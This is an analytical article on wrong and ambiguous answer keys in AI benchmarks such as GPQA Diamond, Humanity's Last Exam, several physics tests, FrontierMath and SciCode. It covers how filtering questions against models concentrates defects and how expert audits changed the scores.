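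Repeating the test reduces the variation between runs but leaves most of the sampling error. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on Diamond. According to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, Epoch measured Kimi K3 at 93.1% with a standard error of 1.49 points. The formula gives 1.8 points for a single run at that score, so the 15 extra runs removed only about a sixth of the error. The rest comes from having just 198 questions.

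An independent estimate of e makes it possible to solve for m instead. LabIndex, another site that tracks benchmarks, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that 5 to 10% of Diamond's questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling near 95%. This estimate is second-hand, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored above 95%. At a score of 96.3%, 5% invalid questions would require a matching rate of at least 26%, about what guessing among four options gives. If 10% were invalid, the rate would have to be at least 63%, so the model would have to reproduce the authors' errors far more often than it would by guessing.

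## Why keeping only questions that models fail collects wrong answers

HLE probably has more wrong answers in its key than GPQA Diamond does, partly because of how its questions were chosen. Contributors first gave each draft question to several leading models, and human reviewers saw it only if the models got it wrong. This *filtering against models* helps keep a test hard, but it can't distinguish a model's mistake from a mistake in the key, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

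Phan and colleagues tried each text question on six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tried questions with images on the four that could read images. They kept an exact-match question only if every model failed it, but allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed.

### What Bayes' rule predicts

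Let d be the share of drafts that are defective, f₁ the share of defective drafts that the models fail, and f₂ the share of sound drafts that they fail. By Bayes' rule, the share of defective questions among the survivors is

d·f₁ / (d·f₁ + (1 − d)·f₂)

Suppose, for illustration, that contributors write 10,000 drafts and 5% of them are defective. The models fail 95% of the 500 defective drafts, so 475 survive. They fail 15% of the 9,500 sound drafts, so 1,425 of those survive. In total, 1,900 drafts (19%) survive, and filtering alone has raised the share that are defective from 5% to 25%.

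Better models might fail only 5% of the sound drafts but still fail 95% of the defective ones, because knowing more chemistry doesn't help a model reproduce a chemist's mistake. Then 475 sound and 475 defective drafts would survive, so half of the resulting test would be defective. Filtering against stronger models gives a harder test with a less reliable answer key. To keep defective questions below 5% of the survivors, at most about one draft in 120 could be defective with the weaker models, and one in 360 with the stronger ones.

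Of HLE's some 70,000 attempts, 13,000 survived, or about 18.6%, which is close to the 19% in the example. Many combinations of error rate and difficulty lead to the same survival rate, so the match doesn't show that 5% of HLE's drafts were defective. The table keeps the survival rate at 18.6% and uses the earlier assumption that the models fail 95% of defective drafts.

| Defective drafts | Sound drafts the models fail | Defective questions among survivors |
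|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8% | 5% |
| 2% | 17.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 26% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 51% |

At this survival rate, the filter multiplies the share of defective questions by about five, whatever the initial share. The true multiplier is probably smaller, because one question could account for several attempts. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers to change a question, for example by adding options, when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. If the 70,000 attempts came from 35,000 different drafts, 37% of the drafts survived and the multiplier is about 2.6.

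A filter might keep a multiple-choice question only if at most one of six models picks the option marked correct. If a question has five options and is so hard that all six models guess at random, it has about a 66% chance of passing, so the filter rejects about a third of such questions even though they are the kind it is meant to keep. An easy question always passes if all six models know the answer and the author has marked the wrong option.

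Badly presented questions are also more likely to be kept, because a garbled formula can make a model fail. HLE's instructions to reviewers mention that models often answer correctly once someone has improved the typesetting of the formulas or turned an image into text. Questions could also be kept because the automatic comparison with the answer key sometimes rejected a correct answer, and the instructions asked reviewers to check that the model really had been wrong.

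### What review could remove

The human reviewers could have caught the defective questions that models failed, but they spent only three to five minutes on each question and didn't have to solve it. They could mark a question "Unsure" if the answer didn't convince them.

This kind of review is good at finding vague questions, subjective questions and trivia, but much worse at finding a wrong sign in a derivation, because reworking the derivation takes more than five minutes. The rubric also rewarded difficulty, and a question with a wrong answer key looks difficult because every model has failed it. One category in the second round did help, because reviewers used it to give a lower mark to very basic questions that the models had missed, and a wrong key is one of the likelier reasons for missing a basic question.

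If a quarter of the surviving questions were defective, as in the example, reviewers would have had to accept sound questions about 1.8 times as often as defective ones to bring the defective share down to 15.4%, the organisers' estimate for the finished set. That seems achievable for people reading quickly, especially with the later corrections from outsiders.

One later step probably worked in the opposite direction. The makers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but not without one, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. This kept the test from measuring search. But finding the keyed answer in a published source is some evidence that the key is right, so the questions they removed probably had correct keys more often than average.

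### The FutureHouse audit

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published the first large outside check in July 2025. It had been testing its agents on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and found many of them puzzling. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that an agent called Crow and independent experts compared 321 text-only questions and their answers with published research. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% or so depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

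FutureHouse's more exact figure for the contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. It blamed the project's practice of rewarding contributors for defeating models, which favours trick questions that can confuse their own authors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

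One question it criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The keyed answer is oganesson, element 118. Oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table, and physicists at Dubna in Russia recorded its first decay in 2002. The author presumably reasoned that an element known from only an atom or two must be rarer than any other.

The case for oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 is weak. Theorists predict that oganesson would be a solid, and it may be too reactive to count as noble. Its atoms last for less than a millisecond, so at almost every moment of 2002 there were none on Earth. Published tables of the Earth's noble gases, including one from 2002, leave it out because geochemists don't count a few atoms in an accelerator as part of the planet. Without oganesson, the answer is radon, which is radioactive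 and decays within days. The question therefore has two defensible answers, and the key accepts the less natural one. A model that answered radon was marked wrong, so the question passed the filter.

A simpler case is a question about how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, for which the question's author cited the American pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the same standard and found that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, while ampoules are for immediate use. An independent expert agreed.

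Crow and the experts relied on published literature, which is a limitation for a test that includes unpublished research. An author who has seen a result in the laboratory may be right when the journals are wrong or out of date. Published papers also contradict each other. So some of the 29% may be sound, although the oganesson and ampoule questions are not.

### The organisers' own checks

Before release, the organisers audited two samples of the questions by having students solve them fully and passing any objections to the question authors for a reply. The first audit identified common faults, such as open-ended questions and answers that depended on rounding. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, then audited the second sample, which led to their estimate of 15.4% for the public set.

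The organisers call this an "expert disagreement rate". The preprint by Phan and colleagues gives 300 questions for each sample, while the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives 200. No whole number of questions out of 200 or 300 gives a rate that rounds to 15.4%, so the organisers must have used another denominator or adjusted the count. The standard error would be 2.1 points for 300 questions and 2.6 for 200, and either way the true rate could easily be 12% or 19%.

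After FutureHouse published its audit, the organisers ran another review of the biology, chemistry and health questions. Several reviewers considered each question, and the authors could answer objections. The disagreement rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, and the organisers describe that method and result as close to FutureHouse's.

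More than a quarter of the single-expert flags disappeared after discussion. Some were rightly dropped, such as those where another reviewer knew of an old paper that settled the matter. But a question's author has an interest in defending it and knows more about it than the reviewers do, so the author can also win the argument when the answer key is wrong. The 18% figure comes from a more careful process than the 25%, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

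### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, researchers at Alibaba, including the team that builds its Qwen models, published a check of the entire set. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues) examined each item's question, answer and author's written solution separately. Outside experts judged all three, and several models attempted each question eight times. Specialists inside the company then decided whether the item could stay unchanged, which required a clear question and a correct answer, not just the absence of an obvious error.

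For items that looked repairable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections, models suggested others, and the internal specialists chose or combined them. The team repaired items only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle the answer. It ended with 668 items verified unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 unresolved.

More than 27% of HLE is sound, because many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the author's written solution, which isn't used in scoring. The team couldn't settle the unresolved items, often because they lay outside the five subjects, and their answer keys may well be right. In engineering and the humanities, for example, the team marked most of the items that failed the first stage as uncertain and found few outright errors. Physics had many uncertain items too, and other experts have audited that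 subject separately.

The published scores allow a better estimate of the share of items that were changed. For most models, Zhai and colleagues report how much the score rose on the full set and how much it rose on the items whose question or answer they had changed. If no other items changed, dividing the first gain by the second gives the changed items' share of the test. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed items, so the share is 26%. The estimate is between 25.9% and 26.2% for five of the seven models in the main results table, and 24% and 29% for the other two. So the team changed the question or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only items on which it ran the models.

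The table shows percentage scores for five of the models. The last column is calculated from the others, treating the changed items as 26% of the test.

| Model | HLE as released | HLE-Verified | Changed items, before | Changed items, after | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
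| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The repaired items were easier than the rest, particularly for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 Fast solves 43% of them but only 24% of the others. The filter would produce this gap. Easy drafts with correct keys never reached the reviewers because the models solved them, but easy drafts with wrong keys got through, and these score as easy questions once someone corrects the key.

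Several of the corrections fit this account. One item describes a patient whose symptoms show a complete failure of the nerve that controls most of the eye muscles, and asks where the damage is. Anatomy textbooks place the nerve's origin in the midbrain, but the answer key had the reticular formation, a network that runs through the whole brainstem. In another item, the key had an algebraic geometry formula that fails for small cases anyone in the field could work out by hand.

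The pattern has two other possible explanations, and the second is harder to dismiss. First, the unchanged group includes the unresolved items, some of which must have wrong keys, which would lower the scores there. But wrong keys should reduce every model's score by roughly the same proportion, and Gemini 3 Pro does about equally well on both groups while Grok does nearly twice as well on the repaired one. Second, models helped to find the errors and suggested repairs, and an item could be sent back for another check if strong models repeatedly failed it. Experts made the final decisions, but checking items most closely where models disagree with the key will tend to move the key towards the models' answers.

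Some repairs are also debatable. One item concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a second model drafts text and the main model accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks what share of the draft the main model should accept when the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 1, because the two calculations give slightly different results on graphics chips. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer who has run this check might prefer the original answer, so the item may have been ambiguous from the start.

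The paper announces results for eight models but tabulates only seven. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical scores on the original questions, both on the full set and on the changed items, which looks like a copying error but could be a coincidence. Neither problem affects the 26% estimate, which the other models' results support.

The repairs also changed what HLE seems to show about models' confidence. Phan and colleagues asked each model how sure it was of its answer, found that models were often sure and wrong, and read this as a sign of hallucination. On the items that Zhai and colleagues repaired, the error in GPT-5.2's stated confidence fell from 63 to 28 points. Part of the apparent overconfidence came from the model being sure of correct answers that didn't match the key.

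### Why the estimates differ

The estimates run from about 15% to 29%, but they measure slightly different things. The organisers' 15.4% covers every subject and counts disagreements that remained after authors had replied. FutureHouse's 29% covers two subjects and counts conflicts with the literature. HLE-Verified's 26% covers the text-only questions and includes questions repaired for unclear wording, whose keyed answers may have been right.

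Question writers and reviewers also apply different standards to the same question. One multiple-choice item asks which of several foods biologists have recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eating. Three of the foods come only from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. That leaves nectar and fungus, and the answer key says nectar. FutureHouse searched the literature and found records of related insects eating nectar, but none of snakeflies doing so.

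The organisers say that some of their multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the available options, and that outside reviewers wrongly looked for independent proof. By this standard the snakefly item is sound, because nectar is more plausible than fungus. But the question asks what biologists have recorded, and a solver can't know that plausibility is enough. An item that depends on an unstated rule for choosing the answer is missing an assumption, so FutureHouse has the stronger case here. This doesn't show how many of the other disputed items have the same flaw.

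Most of the evidence is consistent with 15% to 26% of HLE's items being wrong or ambiguous, leaving aside the 689 items that Zhai and colleagues couldn't resolve. The organisers' estimate of 15.4% is probably too low, since they also got 25% with a different rule for settling disputes. FutureHouse's 29% is probably too high for HLE as a whole, because it comes from subjects in which experts often disagree.

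### HLE's scores and its ceiling

When HLE was new, o1 scored 8.0% on it and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Phan and colleagues noted that these scores were low partly by design, since both models had been used to filter the questions. The models still got some questions right because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. The best score in the *Nature* version is GPT-5's 25.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% on the text questions in HLE-Verified's tests, and Live Science reported a best score of 48.4% in 2026. Newer models have probably passed that.

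The table gives a key ceiling for each estimate of defective items. The last two columns assume matching rates of zero and 20%. The models reached at most about 20% on the changed items before the repair.

| Source of the estimate | Defective items | Ceiling with no matches | Ceiling with one match in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, whole set | 15.4% | 84.6% | 87.7% |
| Organisers, biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% | 85.6% |
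| The same questions, one dissenting expert | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| Zhai and colleagues, text-only questions | 26% | 74% | 79.2% |
| FutureHouse, chemistry and biology | 29% | 71% | 76.8% |

The ceiling for the whole set is therefore probably between 74% and 88%. It would be lower if many of the unresolved items were defective, since even a quarter of them would make up another 7% of the test.

A score of 48.4% is still well below all of these ceilings, so wrong keys can't be the main reason that a system with that score doesn't do better. But if the system never matches a wrong key, its accuracy on the sound items is higher than its score, at about 57% if 15.4% of the items are defective and about 65% if 26% are. It could then gain only 26 to 36 more points, rather than the almost 52 between 48.4% and 100%.

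The organisers expect models to reach this limit, which they call the original benchmark's "noise ceiling". The *Nature* version announces HLE-Rolling, which they will keep correcting and extending so that researchers can switch to it when the best models get there. Corrections will raise the ceiling, but new questions may lower it again if they still have to stump the best available models, because those models now solve many more of the sound drafts than the six models in the original filter did.

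## What happens to scores when experts correct the key

When Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE, models' scores rose by roughly 8 to 12 points. When physicists corrected six tests in their own field in September 2026, one model's scores rose by 9 to 82 points, depending on the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why physicists found leading AI models capable in daily work when the same models scored below 50% on prominent physics tests. Most of the team works at Yale, and a few work at the trading firm Jump Trading, which contributed funding.

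### Six physics tests

Three of the tests reuse existing exercises. UGPhysics has undergraduate problems, PHYBench goes up to Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three, which are the physics part of HLE, CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on the theory of solids and other condensed matter), and CritPt (70 research-style challenges from most areas of physics). The team used only text questions with a definite final answer.

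Each model attempted every question four times. *Mean@4* is its average accuracy over the four attempts, and *pass@4* is the share of questions it solved at least once. The team matched questions to physicists by subfield, and the physicists classified each case as a defective question, a grader error or a model error (a wrong answer to a sound question).

The table gives their counts and the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before and after correction.

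| Test | Defective items | Grader errors | Model errors | Items before and after | Mean@4 before | Mean@4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
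| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | | |

Of the 308 cases in total, 19 (6%) were the model's fault, but this total mixes two different counts. On four of the tests, the physicists looked only at the 250 questions whose answers the grader had rejected, and blamed the model for 12 of them. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they checked questions whether or not the model had failed them, so some of the 51 defective items there had not lowered the model's score.

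Grader errors explain most of the gain on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where a program compares the form of two expressions. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth on top. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball, and got no credit, although this equals the key's √6P/18. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol on PHYBench by 20 points before the correction and trailed it by less than one afterwards. Gemini may have more often written its answers in the form the program accepted.

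### Repairing the questions

CMT-Benchmark offers the cleanest comparison because the same grader marked the answers before and after the corrections, and only the questions and the key changed. The physicists judged 30 of the 50 questions defective, repaired 29 and dropped one.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61% before the repairs, but it could not have scored above 40% without matching the key on some defective questions. Putting S = 61% and e = 60% into the formula for the expected score gives a match on at least 35% of the defective questions, even if the model answered every sound question correctly. Many of the defects were missing assumptions, and a solver can often guess what the author intended.

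One of these questions is about the quantum Ising model, in which tiny magnets tend to align with their neighbours. One field, h, disturbs the magnets, and another, g, pulls them in a fixed direction. The solver must say which of four statements are true. The original key listed the first and third, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose the first and second.

The first statement, that there is a critical point at h = 1, is true for a one-dimensional chain of magnets but not for a two-dimensional grid, and the question didn't give the dimension. The second, that the system changes phase at some finite h, is true only if g is zero. Otherwise the field already favors one direction, and there is no transition.

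The reviewer specified a chain, added "at g = 0" to the second statement and replaced the quantity in the third with the one the author had probably meant. This changed the correct answer to the first, second and third statements, which GPT-5.6 Sol then gave. These changes are all defensible, but a reviewer who took g to be nonzero could have clarified the second statement the other way and kept the author's answer. A reviewer repairing a question with two reasonable readings has to choose one, and this reviewer chose the model's reading.

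CritPt's answers are private, so the physicists had to work out their own. They covered 56 of the 70 challenges because they lacked experts for the rest. They repaired 19 of the 21 defective challenges and dropped the other two.

The 32.3% and 87.5% scores come from tests run under different conditions. Artificial Analysis ran the earlier test, with five attempts at each of the 70 challenges and the official grading. Ansari and colleagues ran the later one on 54 challenges, using a language model to grade responses against their own answers. They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

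Leaving out 14 challenges can't account for the gain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the remaining 56, or about 46 challenges, before anyone had repaired a question. Even if it had failed all 14 that were left out, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the official figure.

The repairs also account for very little of the gain. They raised the score from 82.6% of 56 challenges to 87.5% of 54, or from about 46 solved challenges to about 47. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from replacing the answers, the grader and the way the model ran. The official grader may reject correct answers, as PHYBench's does, or some official answers may be wrong. The physicists could also use AI tools for their own solutions, provided they checked them. If a tool made the same mistake as the tested model, the mistake would count as correct.

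Anthropic separately reached a similar figure. It had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts at each. Anthropic also benefits from high scores, and it used a different judge and set of corrections, so its result is moderate support at best.

### The Kitaev question

CritPt's challenge 44 shows what a repair involves. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit at the corners of a hexagonal grid. Each spin interacts with each of its three neighbours through a different component of its spin, x, y or z. The grid has 3 × 2 repeating cells of two spins each, and its edges wrap around, so there are 12 spins and 18 bonds.

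The solver must give the number of lowest-energy states, how many of those are "flux-free" (a property of the hexagons that the model conserves), and their energy to three decimal places. The question sets the strength of every interaction to 1 but never gives the formula for the energy.

Physicists write such formulas in two ways. Some use the Pauli matrices σ, whose values are +1 and −1, and others use the spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are +½ and −½. Each interaction multiplies two of them, and

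S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4

so every energy in the second version is a quarter of the energy in the first. On a very large grid, the lowest energy per spin is about −0.787 in one and −0.197 in the other. Multiplying all energies by the same number doesn't change which states are lowest or how many there are, so the first two answers come out the same. A solver who chose the wrong version would get two of the three numbers right and still fail the challenge.

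The reviewer added the formula in Pauli matrices, with a minus sign in front of each interaction, and left the question as it was, so the solver still has to do the same physics. For this item, the new answer is also easy to check without relying on the reviewer's algebra, because 12 spins have only 2¹² = 4,096 basis states, and an ordinary computer can find the lowest energies of a system that small.

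It is less certain whether the original was defective. Alexei Kitaev used Pauli matrices when he introduced the model, and the challenge's author may have thought that any specialist would do the same. The physicists count a missing assumption as a defect if a solver can't infer it unambiguously from the question. They point out that both versions are common, so the item was defective by that rule, although many solvers would have guessed correctly.

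### What an audit of failures leaves out

On HLE-Physics and the three tests built from existing exercises, the team dropped defective items instead of repairing them. It also chose which items to check based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. The model had up to five attempts at each of the 202 HLE-Physics questions, and reviewers checked only the 98 it failed every time. They judged 86 of these defective. That is 43% of the full set, far above the 15% to 26% defect rate that seemed likely for HLE as a whole.

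GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit because the reviewers removed 86 questions that the model had failed. It didn't answer more questions correctly. It got about 95 of 202 right before the audit and about 91 of 116 after. Removing any 86 of its failures would have raised the score about as much, so the result depends on whether the reviewers were right about those 86.

The other models' scores suggest that most of the 86 dropped questions had wrong keys. If each model did equally well on the 116 remaining questions before and after the audit, Claude Fable 5 had earned about 7 points on the dropped ones, or 8%, compared with 76% on the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro had earned about 9%, compared with 65%. Wrong keys would produce this gap. Sound questions that are too hard for all of today's models would too, but they would have to be much harder than the rest of the set.

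Reviewers who check only a model's failures also miss every defective item whose key the model happened to match. Suppose a test has 70 sound items and 30 defective ones, and a model solves 56 of the sound items (80%) and matches the key on 9 of the defective ones. Reviewers check its 35 failures and remove the 21 defective items among them. The model's score is now 65 out of 79, or 82.3%, a little above its true accuracy of 80%. If the reviewers also mistake 3 of its 14 real errors for defects, the score becomes 65 out of 76, or 85.5%. Mistaking a defective item for a real error would lower the score.

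CMT-Benchmark shows that a model can be marked correct on many defective questions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 36 of the 50 original questions at least once and never solved the other 14. Since 30 of the 50 were defective, it must have solved at least 16 defective questions. An audit of only the questions it never solved would have missed these.

This selection also favours the model that made it. If only GPT-5.6 Sol matches an ambiguous item's key, the item stays and counts against Fable 5. If only Fable 5 matches it, reviewers drop the item and Fable 5 loses the credit. The two models were almost level on HLE-Physics before the audit, at 47.3% and 47.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol led by three percentage points after it. That lead amounts to three or four of the 116 questions, so the selection alone could have produced it.

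### How far to trust the reviewers

Physics PhD students reviewed these four tests. For each question, they saw the key, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI system. A reviewer who reads a fluent derivation before attempting the problem may adopt its assumptions, and one who is short of time may accept the AI's verdict. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading any official solution, but only one reviewer handled each question.

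Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56. In 34 of these disputes, one student blamed the item and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. A third reviewer settled every dispute.

On HLE-Physics, reviewers disagreed about whether the item was defective or the model was wrong in 13 cases, which is more than the eight model errors in the final count. If all 13 items belonged in the test and GPT-5.6 Sol failed them every time, its score would be about 71% instead of 79%. This is pessimistic, since the third reviewer must have decided at least some cases correctly, but the model would still score well above 47%.

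Some of the 86 rejected keys are indisputably wrong. In one question, four stars appear at equal angles to one another in one frame of reference. In another frame, the first and second stars are at a right angle and the third is at 135° to both. The solver must find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between the first and fourth stars. Under relativity, certain ratios built from these terms are the same in every frame, so the answer equals (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°), which is 2 − √2. The key gives −√2. No cosine exceeds 1, so the ratio can't be negative, and anyone who checked the sign would have seen the mistake.

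The makers of the six tests do not appear to have published replies. Replies could change the number of items judged defective. In the HLE organisers' own review, discussion reduced the disputed share from 25% to 18%. If discussion cleared the same proportion of the 86 physics items judged defective, about 62 would remain. GPT-5.6 Sol's score would then be about 65% if it failed all the cleared items. CritPt's makers could settle more than anyone else by comparing their private answers with the physicists'.

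A blind audit of all the items would remove most of these doubts. Reviewers would solve each question before seeing the key or any model's answer, then compare the answers without knowing which came from the author and which from a model. Even a sample would help. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 HLE-Physics questions in the audit run, and nobody on the team checked them. If reviewers blindly solved 30 of these and found three wrong keys, they could estimate that 10% of the 104 were defective, with a standard error of about 5 points. They would also learn how often they fail on sound questions, which an audit of failures can't show. A blind audit would take longer, though, since a hard question can take a specialist hours.

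### FrontierMath

Reviewers can be more certain in mathematics, because they can usually prove that an answer is wrong. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians and released in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2%. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent a few weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a problem whose answer a program can check.

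On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and started a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the outcome, dated 12 June. In the three easier tiers, the team corrected 123 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems had errors, and the team corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%.

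Careful authorship doesn't prevent errors in very hard questions. The error rate is close to those for HLE-Physics (43%) and CritPt (38%), even though the three projects recruited and reviewed their authors differently. Epoch doesn't say how many of its corrections changed an answer and how many only clarified a question.

An audit that relies on AI models to flag suspicious problems will miss an author's mistake if the models all make the same mistake. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 search for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked what they found.

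The effect of the corrections is hard to separate from the progress of the models, because the scores before and after correction come from different models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4. If 38% of those problems were defective and the model matched none of their answer keys, it had already solved about 61% of the sound ones. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected version and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%.

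OpenAI then reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch scores models on. Epoch keeps the other two of the tier's 43 problems public. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it in any run, so Astra could complete the list while still missing a problem in its own scored run. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched, and Epoch declared it saturated 14 months later.

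As on GPQA Diamond, a score this high limits how many keys can be wrong: at most a few of the 41, unless Astra shares the authors' mistakes or has seen their answers. Lucky guesses hardly affect the limit here, because the model has to produce each answer itself.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that Epoch found was not statistically significant. Training on the solutions would produce the opposite pattern, but this result is for an older model on the older version of the benchmark.

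A correct answer doesn't prove that the model did the intended mathematics. At launch, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems, and those solutions relied on correct but unjustified assumptions. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work on one problem. Jay Pantone, a Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

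### SciCode

SciCode is the clearest example of how a faulty key affects a benchmark whose scores have stalled. Models write programs for research problems in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and mathematics. The key is a set of automatic tests that compare a program's output with stored numbers. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves it only if it passes the tests for every step.

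By July 2026, the best scores on the test had stopped rising. Artificial Analysis reported that the strongest models solved 56% to 60% of steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined all 65 problems in the scored part of the test to find out why.

The experts found 263 defects. One problem had no unique answer, so they dropped it and corrected the other 64. Of the defects, 192 could cause the tests to reject a correct program, and these defects affected 155 of the 287 steps and 58 of the 64 problems. Most of them take a specialist to recognise.

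The largest group, 77 defects, came from conventions that the question left open. One problem requires splitting a matrix into two factors by a standard method. In the last column, a solver can stop or apply one more step that flips two signs without changing the product, but the test accepted only the version with the extra step. In another problem, a wrong sign in the stored solution produced a matrix that cannot represent a rotation. Some tests required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, finer than the rounding errors that build up in an ordinary calculation. Others required a simulation to use one particular sequence of random numbers.

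Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on both versions with the same software. This table shows four of them.

| Model | Steps before | Steps after | Whole problems before | Whole problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |

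ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had solved the most whole problems on the original test but came sixth on the corrected one. Hu and colleagues take such changes in rank as a sign that the test can distinguish between models again. The evidence for this is mixed. The twelve models' step scores spanned 15 points before the correction and about 15 after it. Most of the scores come from a single run, and a few problems can change a model's rank.

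The correction did remove a limit on scores that all the models shared. The limit wasn't absolute, since Seed 2.1 Pro had solved 17 problems when only six were free of defects that could reject a correct program. It must have passed at least 11 defective problems, presumably by choosing the same conventions as the author.

Hu and colleagues checked every problem, so their audit doesn't share the selection bias of the HLE-Physics one. But they did all the reviewing themselves, and they acknowledge that this isn't blind external validation. Of their corrections, 192 made it easier for a correct program to pass and only 8 made a lenient test stricter. Overly strict tests may be more common, but they are also easier to find, because people look into why a program was rejected and overlook wrong programs that pass.

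Stating a convention in the question could also give the solver a hint. The corrected test limits this worry with a harder setting, which leaves out the expert-written background notes that SciCode normally supplies. When Hu and colleagues withheld the notes, the share of whole problems GPT-5.5 solved fell from 90.6% to 65.6%. In one problem on light scattering, the models they examined used the wrong momentum for a reflected photon unless they had the notes, which included the right one. The corrected test can still measure progress without the notes, although scores with them are close to the maximum.

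### Finding suspect items from response patterns

Auditing all 14,000 questions in a test such as MMLU is slow, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to decide which questions an expert should check first.

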